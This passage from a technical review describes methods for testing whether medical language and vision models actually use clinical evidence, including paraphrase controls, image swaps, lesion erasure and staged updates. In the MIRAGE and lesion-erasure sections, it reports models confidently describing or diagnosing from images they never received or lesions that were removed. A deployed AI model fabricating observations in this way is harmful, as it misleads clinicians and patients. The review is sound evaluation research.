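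Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this work on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models. They compared four edits with matched paraphrases across three questions, five measures and both models, for a total of 120 tests. Only five differences were significant after correction for the number of tests, all from the excitable style on the smaller model. These five may be slightly inflated, because some excitable rewrites were so long that the paraphrases did not fully match them. The effects of the two gender edits did not differ significantly from those of rewording.

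This doesn't show that gender had no effect. A hundred cases are enough to detect only fairly large differences, and the smaller model recommended resources in 99% of the original cases, so its answers had little room to change. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning slightly, in which case the gender edits would have had to change more answers to stand out. To support a claim of no effect, an evaluator has to show that any effect is small. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) did this for pain ratings. None of its 1,386 comparisons across 17 models was significant after correction, and it could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. For decisions about opioids, one of its two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

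Real effects can still be detected after controlling for paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But a regression measuring the direction of the shift found that making the person female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This shift was consistent and isn't explained by rewording, but it rarely changed the answer because the model usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other.

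The direction of the shifts might have mattered in another of their re-analyses, which used DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people. Describing the person as Black instead of White raised Llama 3.1 70B's log odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. They call this effect indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing, but their tests on this benchmark compared only the sizes of the shifts. Paraphrases could move individual answers just as far but in opposite directions, so that the average shift would be near zero instead of 1.00.

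### Why noise flatters a model in a swap test

Random changes in a model's answers make it look worse than it is in a test for bias, where the answer should stay the same. In a swap test, where the answer should change, they can be mistaken for use of the evidence. This problem is probably greatest on near ties such as those in MedEinst, where a small change in the prompt is enough to change the answer.

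An invented example shows how to correct for this. Two models have each correctly diagnosed 100 patients with influenza from notes that report a negative NS1 test. The evaluator then gives each model two new versions of every case. The swapped version reports a positive test, which makes dengue the correct diagnosis. The paraphrase reports the same negative result in different words.

| Invented results | Dengue | Another disease | Influenza |
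|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, swapped | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| Model A, paraphrase | 12 | 13 | 75 |
| Model A, difference | +28 | +2 | −30 |
| Model B, swapped | 35 | 3 | 62 |
| Model B, paraphrase | 2 | 2 | 96 |
| Model B, difference | +33 | +1 | −34 |

Model A's apparent lead disappears once the evaluator subtracts the paraphrase results. Model A has the higher flip rate, 55% against 38%, and reaches the new diagnosis more often, but it also diagnoses dengue in 12 patients whose test is still negative. After the subtraction, the positive test accounts for 28 of Model A's dengue diagnoses and 33 of Model B's. With 100 cases, that difference could be due to chance.

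Model A's changes to another disease are almost as common after the paraphrase as after the swap, so most of them come from instability.

The evaluator can test the difference case by case with McNemar's test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend for detecting direction. Suppose Model A answered "dengue" to both versions for 6 patients, only to the swapped version for 34, and only to the paraphrase for 6. If the test result had no effect, the 40 patients given that answer on only one version should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 6 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

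The evaluator has to paraphrase the same cases used in the swap. If these are cases the model got right the first time, some of the answers were lucky and may change on any second attempt. The evaluator can see how many do from the paraphrase results.

Adewuyi and colleagues had no paraphrase control in MamaBench. They ran every model at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word each time. This removes most of the variation between runs, but not the sensitivity to wording.

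### A full set of controls

A swap test with all its controls needs five kinds of comparison. The table applies them to the dengue clinic.

| Comparison | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive edit | The NS1 result, from negative to positive | Switch to dengue |
| Irrelevant edit | A fact with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as who came with the patient | Keep the diagnosis |
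| Paraphrase | Only the wording | Keep the diagnosis |
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Keep the diagnosis |
| Reordered options | The order of the listed diagnoses | Keep the diagnosis, whatever its new letter |

At least one decisive edit should be so obvious that any working model will respond, because otherwise a null result might mean only that the test is too weak. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. For an irrelevant edit, they kept the same question and made the patient a year older, which had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. If an irrelevant fact changes more diagnoses than a paraphrase of the same length, the model is reacting to content that it should ignore. (Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care study used neutral and redundant evidence for a similar purpose.)

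Repeated runs show how often a model gives different answers to the same case. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases through six models, most of them ten times, and found that pairs of runs disagreed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. For their main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 8.7% overall, but it ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, so an evaluator should measure the rate separately for each kind of decision. With the temperature set to 0, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same answers on every run, while runs of a model on a commercial server still disagreed 2.3% of the time.

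Some models are too unstable to test. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports dropping one small medical model because its predictions matched across repeated runs for only 3.72% of cases.

Repeated runs can't replace the paraphrase as a baseline. In the MedPerturb re-analysis, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than repeated runs did, but the effects of 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in results.

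Reordering the options guards against a preference for a position in the list. If "influenza" is always option A, a model that favours the first option will seem to favour the common disease. The wording of the options can also matter. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that gaps between models' scores in different languages shrank when each answer option was scored by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording.

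### The size and direction of a change

Many clinical judgements are matters of degree, unlike a diagnosis, which either changes or doesn't. For these judgements, an evaluator also needs to know the direction and size of any change. *DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2026) took the notes of 1,001 intensive-care patients and changed one vital sign or demographic detail at a time, such as raising a heart rate from 94 to 120. Eight models predicted whether each patient would die and which of four ranges the length of stay would fall into. A worse vital sign should raise the predicted risk of death and lengthen the predicted stay.

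The researchers used both the full notes and short versions with only demographic details and vital signs. The table gives four of the models' results for length of stay after changes to vital signs.

| Model | Full notes: answers changed | Full notes: right direction | Short notes: answers changed | Short notes: right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 0.8% | 68.4% | 9.1% | 77.5% |
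| Phi-4 | 1.6% | 71.1% | 36.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.1% | 57.6% | 27.2% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.3% | 56.2% | 39.8% | 86.9% |

On the full notes, GPT-4.1-mini changed its answer more often than any other model, but its predictions moved in the right direction only 56% of the time, barely above chance. GPT-OSS-120B did no better on the short notes, although it changed more than a quarter of its answers. The flip rate alone would have suggested that both models were using the vital signs.

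The direction of a shift can also be misleading on its own. Phi-4's predictions on the full notes moved the right way 71% of the time, but the average shift rounded to zero. Tagliabue and colleagues also checked whether larger changes in severity produced larger shifts, and on the full notes they did so consistently for five of the eight models. Shifts that pass this check are in the right order but could still be the wrong size. For a diagnosis, the likelihood ratio of the finding would give the correct size, but DeVisE has no such standard for length of stay.

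The expected direction is not always certain either, since a sicker patient may die sooner and so have a shorter stay. Some of the new values are also barely plausible, because the researchers drew them evenly from wide ranges. The range for a "very low" heart rate, for example, runs from 1 to 40 beats a minute. A model may be right to discount such values.

In DeVisE, changing the patient's race or gender altered up to 23% of the predictions, depending on the model. DeVisE has no paraphrase control, so the results don't show how many of those changes rewording alone would have produced.

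Across all eight models, changing a vital sign altered 3.4% of the length-of-stay answers on the full notes and 29.0% on the short ones. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in the full notes dilutes the vital signs. This could be sensible, since a doctor who knows the patient's history should also give less weight to one reading, or it could mean that the models miss the reading in a long text. The models' accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because it averaged 29% on the full notes and 26% on the short ones, and guessing among the four ranges would score about 25%.

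## Removing evidence: blank images and single findings

A removal test withholds some or all of the evidence and checks how much the answer changes. It takes less work than a swap test because nobody has to write a believable alternative finding, but its results are harder to interpret because a correct answer should often stay the same. At the dengue clinic, deleting a negative NS1 result lowers the probability of influenza from about 97% to 90%, so influenza is still the best answer. The diagnosis should change only if the deleted finding was the reason for choosing it over the usual diagnosis.

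### Passing a test without seeing all of it

The partial-input baseline, an older form of the removal test, checks the questions rather than the model. As *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes, researchers keep only one part of the question in every training and test example, train a system from scratch on what is left, and test it. If the system scores above chance, that part alone contains clues to the answers.

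In the standard example, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A system that sees only the second sentence should be right about a third of the time. On SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, Feng and colleagues' system scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone and 88.3% from both. The second sentences contained clues to the answer because of their writers' habits. For example, writers often used "sleeping" and "cat" in sentences meant to contradict the first.

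This result shows that the questions contain a shortcut, but not that a system given both sentences uses it, because the baseline is a different system that had nothing else to learn from. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats it for language models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. The 2026 paper addresses the objection by moving the suspected clue, leaving the error where it is, and checking whether the model's answer changes with the clue.

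Even when a baseline that sees only part of the input fails, the questions can still be answerable without the full evidence. Feng and colleagues took a system that saw only the second sentence of each pair and added the last noun of the first. It then solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one pair, the noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". People in these sentences usually smile at cameras, so the system could guess "contradiction" without reading the rest of the first sentence.

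Elazar and colleagues object to hiding part of a finished system's input, because the system has never seen such input and its answer may reflect how unusual the question is. They instead replaced the first sentence with one from an unrelated example, which nearly always makes "leaves it open" the right answer, and counted how often the system's answer changed. When they put more worked examples in the prompt of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, its accuracy rose, but its answers changed less often when the first sentence was replaced.

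Current models can also answer some questions when they see only part of them. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from the Polish specialist exams for doctors and dentists. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the five answer options of the text questions, it chose correctly 42.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

One of the exam's image questions shows how this is possible. It asks which statement about an injury on a brain scan is false. Four of the options describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, and the fifth describes the usual cause of a different kind of bleed. Anyone who knows the medicine can pick the fifth without seeing the scan or the question. This is a weakness in the question, but the reasoning is sound and doesn't depend on how common a disease is.

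Success on a fragment also says little about how a model uses the whole, as the cancer trials with reversed abstracts showed.

### Blank images

Questions about medical images suit removal tests because the evidence comes as a separate file. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) selected 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors that they judged to require the image. They ran each question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one.

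| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied most on the images, but they also report that its accuracy fell largely because it refused to answer, which counted as an error. Refusing is the right response to a missing image. It shows that the model detected that the image was missing, but not how much weight the model gives to an image it can see. A model that only checked whether a scan was present, and ignored its details, would produce the same drop.

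The small drops are ambiguous too. Three models scored at least 77% with no image, so the text of many questions must have been enough to answer them. One question described a skin lesion's size, colour, texture and borders, along with the patient's age and history.

Pokrywka and colleagues split questions by how much they depended on the image. On the 140 questions where the image mattered most, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.3% without it and 73.6% with it. On the other 146, it scored 80.8% without the image and 84.3% with it. An average over both groups would understate how much the model used images where they were needed.

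Many models don't refuse to answer when the image is missing. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call an answer a "mirage" if it describes, without any sign of doubt, an image the model never received. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the additional instructions that evaluators commonly use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

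Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but more answers named a disease, and serious conditions such as heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers came up often. A photograph that failed to upload could therefore lead to a diagnosis of skin cancer. These answers show the model's output without any evidence, and their frequencies clearly don't match how common the diseases are.

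A second measure from the same study, the mirage score, is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, four models averaged between 70% and 80%. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even though all of its accuracy above chance came from the images.

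Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on more than half a million questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This model is a partial-input baseline in the original sense. Its score is strong evidence that the benchmark's wording gives away answers, but it can't show that the leading models found the same clues.

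The instructions matter as well. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly, but they haven't established the mechanism. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of it in models' internal signals. A test that explicitly asks the model to guess can therefore miss shortcuts that the model uses in normal operation.

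As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of five-option questions about microscope images, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Both figures are misleading. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about half the questions, so the filter would delete about half of a sound test. The 15.4% score is below the 20% expected by chance because the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong from the text, and when the model relies on the text again, it is likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

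### Why a swapped image tells more than a blank one

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the evidence. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared five conditions: the real image, a plain grey one, the real image cut into shuffled patches, no image, and a look-alike. The table gives accuracy on 400 medical questions under the first four conditions. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, and the last three are further-trained versions of the first.

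| Model | Real | Blank | Shuffled | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

When the images are replaced with blank grey squares, the original model loses 13.0 points and the version trained on image questions loses 12.5, which suggests that they rely on images about equally. When the images are left out, the losses are 22.0 and 4.0 points, which suggests that the original relies on them much more. Both conditions remove all the visual evidence, so the difference between the two results must come from how each model responds to a grey square or a missing file, not from how much it relies on images.

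In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays showed particular findings, and in one condition replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Three models that normally used the X-rays answered "no" whenever they answered, though one of them, Gemma-4-26B, usually declined because there was "no chest" in the picture. The three kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers because their default answer of "no" happened to be right in those cases.

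A blank image shows only how the model answers without evidence, and the model may react to the image being unusual. Using another patient's X-ray instead avoids that problem. If the second X-ray shows the opposite finding, the correct answer changes too, so the evaluator can tell whether the model followed the evidence.

Lotfinia and colleagues used two kinds of swap on each X-ray that a system had read correctly. An opposite-label swap changes whether the finding is present, so the answer should change. A same-label swap brings in a different patient with the same status for that finding, so the answer should stay the same. The second swap serves the purpose of a paraphrase control, because two patients' X-rays differ in many ways besides the finding in question. Subtracting its rate of change from the first gives the part that follows the finding:

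response to the finding = answers changed by opposite-label swap − answers changed by same-label swap

A system that gives the same answer to every image scores zero, no matter how often that answer is correct. The table covers seven of the eight systems in the study. Some differences do not quite equal the sum of the columns because a few cases had a usable answer under only one swap.

| System | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Difference |
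|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first four systems clearly used the images, yet when the new X-ray showed the opposite, they still repeated between 40% and 52% of the answers that had been correct for the original. Mistral changed its answers about as often when it shouldn't have as when it should, and LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

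A kept answer can mean that a system ignored the X-ray and relied on what usually goes with the question, but it can also come from a misreading or a labelling error. The image-only classifier has no language model and never reads the question's wording, yet it kept about 40% of its correct answers. It may favour whichever answer was more common for a finding in its training data, and it also misreads X-rays. The labels are imperfect too, since they come from radiology reports. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases agreed with the labels on 86% and 82% of them, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

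Accuracy alone would have hidden the difference between these systems. Over all 2,548 questions, the text-only MedGemma scored 55.3%, ahead of Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On one group of questions where the finding was present in every case, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B because it nearly always answered "yes". On the questions that needed the image, Gemma-4-26B was 10.4 points ahead when accuracy on "yes" cases was averaged with accuracy on "no" cases.

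Zafar and colleagues got a more pessimistic result when they replaced each image with its closest look-alike. Accuracy, measured against the original answer, fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The medical swaps seem to have hardly affected the models' answers. However, the matching procedure required only that the replacement image came with a different answer, which could have been to a different question. If an X-ray paired with "Is there a fracture?" is replaced by one paired with "Is this the left lung?", the correct answer to the first question may not change. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem by matching on the finding itself.

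### Erasing only the finding

Swapping the whole image changes the patient as well as the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, removed only the lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and used software to fill the gap with matching tissue. As a control, they made the same edit to an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion in place. They measured the share of erased images that a model called clear or referred to a specialist, minus the same share for the control images. This difference is zero both for a model that calls every edited image clear and for one that never changes its answer.

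Nine commercial models correctly reported between 83% and 89% of the lesions in the original images. After Gurram and colleagues erased the lesions, the models still reported them in 41% to 62% of the images. None reported a lesion in a blank image, so all nine would have scored perfectly on a test that used only blank images, despite their false reports on the erased ones.

Traces that the software may have left of some lesions don't seem to explain the result. Specialists reviewed 36 of the erased images and accepted 20 as free of the lesion, and the models still reported a lesion in 43% of those 20. On a separate set of images, the current systems Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still reported between 31% and 42% of the erased lesions.

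The models reported lesions less often, 9% to 31% of the time, in unedited images that had never contained one. This suggests that something around an erased lesion makes a positive answer more likely. In colonoscopy, for instance, the lesion-free images showed normal landmarks, whereas the edited ones showed a stretch of bowel where a polyp had been. The two kinds of image also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

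A model can be trained to pass these tests and still fail in practice. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased images, and it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions while still finding 85% of real ones. But on pairs of unedited frames from the same patient's colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model it was trained from. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from another hospital. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found a similar limit in training models to reject missing or wrong images. The training eliminated mirages on blank images, but the remaining mirages occurred on wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan.

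### Removing one finding from the notes

Evidence is easier to remove from text than from an image. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) deleted one clause at a time from short symptom descriptions and recorded the probabilities given by Clef-Flash, a model that scores a fixed list of diseases. In one description, removing "dry silvery scales peeling off" cut the probability of psoriasis from over 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model switched to impetigo, a skin infection. Removing any other clause made almost no difference.

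The scales decided that answer, and they are a textbook sign of psoriasis, but the model may have learned only that the phrase goes with the label. A simple classifier that counts words scored 98.75% on the same dataset, compared with 95.42% for Clef-Flash. Ahmed tested only four accounts, written for the purpose, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the model in general.

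*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) applies the test to whole sources of evidence, deleting one at a time from the final chart an AI agent had assembled. In 37 cases of pancreatitis, deleting the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that leak from an inflamed pancreas, lowered accuracy by 54.1 points, or 20 cases. Deleting any other source made no difference. Across all diseases, deleting the CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points, while deleting the physical examination, vital signs or routine blood tests changed it by 1.3 points or less.

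A large drop in accuracy after removing strong evidence is a good sign that the model was using that evidence. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians ranked the most important clues in 40 rare cases and removed them step by step. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5%. Ajmal M. and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the model's reasoning, but a careful doctor should often miss a rare disease too without the clues that identify it. A model that still named the right disease might have recognised a published case. The original narratives also included the name of the diagnosis, so comparing results with them partly measures the effect of removing the answer.

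A drop close to zero is harder to interpret, because the agent may have ignored the physical examination or the examination may have added nothing to the scans. Distinguishing these possibilities requires removing findings in combination.

### Measuring how findings work together

Liao and colleagues audited five small open models. They selected eight findings from each of 500 DDXPlus cases and showed the models every possible combination of them, 256 per case. The models chose from a list of diagnoses, and the researchers recorded the log probability of each option. They found that much of the conflicting evidence in medical cases is legitimate.

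They then calculated a margin, the gap between a diagnosis and its nearest rival:

v(T) = score of the diagnosis − highest score of any other diagnosis

Here T is the set of findings given to the model. The margin is positive when the model scores the diagnosis above the alternatives and negative when it scores an alternative higher. Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, margins capture shifts that a flip rate misses.

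The interaction of a set of findings S is the part of the margin that comes from having them together. It adds and subtracts the margins for every subset T of S, including the empty one:

I(S) = sum over all T in S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The vertical bars stand for the number of findings in a set. For two findings, A and B, the formula reduces to four terms:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

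The dengue clinic illustrates the result. There are only two possible diseases, so a correct reasoner's margin for dengue equals the log odds of dengue. Before any test, those odds are 1 to 9, so the margin is −2.2. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 9 adds 2.2, and one with a ratio of 81 adds 4.4. The table shows three pairs of findings.

| Pair of findings | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
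|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 9 | −2.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| One finding with a ratio of 9, recorded twice | −2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| "Sample 417 is positive" and "her sample is 417" | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

In the first row, each finding contributes the same amount whether or not the other is there, so the interaction is zero. In the second row, the notes contain the same fact twice. Deleting either copy alone leaves the margin at 0, but deleting both lowers it by 2.2. Removing one finding at a time would therefore make both copies look unused. An evaluator can guard against this by removing everything that carries the same information together.

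The last row has the opposite problem. Neither line means anything alone, but together they amount to a positive test with a ratio of 81. Adding each line by itself to otherwise empty notes would make both seem irrelevant.

All three rows describe correct reasoning, so a large interaction isn't in itself an error. When the list has more than two diseases, even a perfect reasoner can produce interactions between independent findings, because the strongest competing disease may change with the combination of findings.

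### What testing one finding at a time misses

Liao and colleagues' medical reviewers examined 130 interactions, each involving up to three findings, and classed 11 as invalid or as shortcuts. In several of these, the absence of recent travel increased a model's support for asthma, allergic sinusitis or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, details about a rash supported a diagnosis of hernia.

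Testing findings one at a time would have caught none of the 11, and testing pairs as well would have caught 4. The audit of up to three findings caught all 11, but only because the reviewers' sample came from the audit's own output, so nobody knows how many faulty patterns involve four or more findings. The number of combinations per case also rises quickly, from 9 for single findings to 37 when pairs are added and 93 when triples are added.

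For their sample of 130, Liao and colleagues chose strong interactions and deliberately included 20 that their software had flagged as suspicious uses of absent findings. All 11 faulty patterns were among those 20. The sample shows that such errors exist and where to look for them, but 11 out of 130 is not a failure rate, and estimating one would require a random sample.

A faulty pattern also may not affect the diagnosis. In the hernia example, removing the details about the skin increased the model's margin for hernia and left its ranking unchanged. Some other notes mentioned a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Deleting that line, by contrast, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's margin for the disease by 9.5 without changing its answer, and lowered BioMistral-7B's margin by 6.1, which changed its answer. Family history is relevant to this disease, but a drop of 9.5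 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of more than 13,000. That figure is only a rough guide because the scores aren't reliable probabilities, but it suggests that Qwen2.5-7B responded more to the name of the disease than to the medical meaning of the line.

Findings that report an absence need particular care because deleting "no chest pain" from the notes only removes the information about chest pain, whereas replacing it with "chest pain" asserts the opposite. Suppose that 90% of patients with pericarditis have chest pain, compared with 20% of those with influenza, and that without this finding the odds of pericarditis against influenza are 1 to 4. With "no chest pain" in the notes, the probability of pericarditis is 3%. Deleting the line should raise it to 20%, and asserting chest pain should raise it to 53%. An evaluator who deletes the line but expects a rise to 53% will wrongly conclude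 that the model underuses the finding.

Deleting a finding can also change the model's output in itself, because the notes become shorter and the model may treat the omission as information. Liao and colleagues repeated part of the audit with "not specified" in place of each hidden finding. The number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 in BioMistral-7B, so most of them had depended on the deletion. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell only from 2.38 to 2.17.

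## Evidence that arrives in stages

In a staged test, an evaluator gives a model the facts of a case one part at a time and asks for its judgement after each part. In the dengue clinic case, the evaluator would describe the woman's fever, headache and aching muscles, ask how likely dengue is, then add a new finding and ask again. The two answers show whether the estimate moved, in which direction and how far.

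The first answer also measures the model's own prior, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume one. Suppose the model puts dengue at 10% before a finding with a likelihood ratio of 9 and at 25% after it. The correct updated probability is 50%, so the model has given the evidence half its proper weight (a b1 of 0.5).

When the stages share one conversation, the model can see its first estimate, which can influence its second. Running each stage in a fresh session removes this influence, and comparing the results of the two procedures shows how large it was.

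### Agreeing with a panel of experts

Medical educators have long used a staged test called the script concordance test. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis such as a possible diagnosis, and one new fact. The test-taker then rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually on a five-point scale from "much less likely" through "no change" to "much more likely".

A panel of experienced doctors rates the same questions, and each rating earns credit according to how many of them chose it, so there is no single correct answer. Suppose six of ten experts think a negative NS1 test makes dengue somewhat less likely, three think it makes dengue much less likely, and one sees no change. Under the usual scoring, those three ratings earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

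McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave language models 750 of these questions, drawn from ten datasets across several specialties and countries. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, GPT-4o scored 63.9%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models were compared with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors who supervise residents. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

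The models chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognise facts that should have changed nothing. A model that relied on its prior would make the opposite mistake and answer "no change" too often. These results point to overreaction, whereas *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that models updated too little. The results may differ because that study used pretrained models, or because of the answer format, which lets a model pick "much more likely" without assigning a particular probability.

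PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gives this some support: GPT-4o scored 63.6%, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first in the larger comparison.

How much these scores mean depends on the panel. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the link between agreeing with the experts and using information well as an inference. That inference can fail when the experts share an error. The residents in Phang's experiment became more confident in a disease after reading findings that were typical of it but did not distinguish it from the alternatives. If panel members did the same, a model that correctly answered "no change" would lose points. Attending physicians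 also have much the same training as the panel, so part of their lead may come from shared habits in using the scale.

The five ratings also don't correspond to fixed changes in the odds. A positive test that multiplies the odds of dengue by ten could reasonably count as "somewhat" or "much" more likely, and a model that consistently chose the stronger word would look overconfident next to a cautious panel. Evaluators could check this with questions about tests that have published likelihood ratios, by calculating the correct change and comparing both the panel and the model with it.

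Even a perfect score would not rule out diagnoses driven by base rates. The test measures only how well a model judges how a fact changes the likelihood, so a model can rate every fact correctly and still name influenza at the end of every case.

### Two thousand intensive-care patients

Zeng and Zhang used probabilities instead of ratings, which makes the size of a change measurable. They matched the records of 1,000 intensive-care patients who later needed a ventilator with those of 1,000 who did not, by sex, age and type of unit. Each patient had up to four snapshots, taken 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission. For each snapshot, a model estimated the 24-hour risk of needing a ventilator.

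The first experiment used the records unaltered. Each model assessed every snapshot twice, once without its previous assessment and once with it, and could keep or revise that assessment. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, seeing the previous assessment moved the estimate further from the actual outcome in 46% of cases and closer in 30%. Seven other open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, showed the same tendency to a lesser degree.

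Reliance on the earlier assessment may not explain all of this harm, because seeing it also raised Qwen3-8B's estimates by 9.5 points on average. Fewer than half of the snapshots came within 24 hours of a patient going on a ventilator, so raising every estimate would have made most of them worse.

The second experiment kept the previous assessment fixed and changed the new measurements. In the strongest worsening version, the patient took 14 more breaths a minute, had an oxygen saturation seven points lower, and needed four more litres of oxygen a minute. Qwen3-8B's estimates rose in at least 97% of cases when the evidence worsened, at every strength tested, and fell in 87% to 92% when it improved. Larger changes in the measurements almost always produced larger revisions. Repeating the old measurements moved the estimates by less than one point on average, so the model was reacting to the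 measurements' content, not just to extra text.

Strong worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while strong improvement lowered it by only 26. This difference alone is not a bias, because a correct reasoner starting from a risk of 30% would also respond unequally to equally strong findings. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the risk by 49 points, to 79%, and an equally strong finding in the other direction would lower it by 25 points, to 5%.

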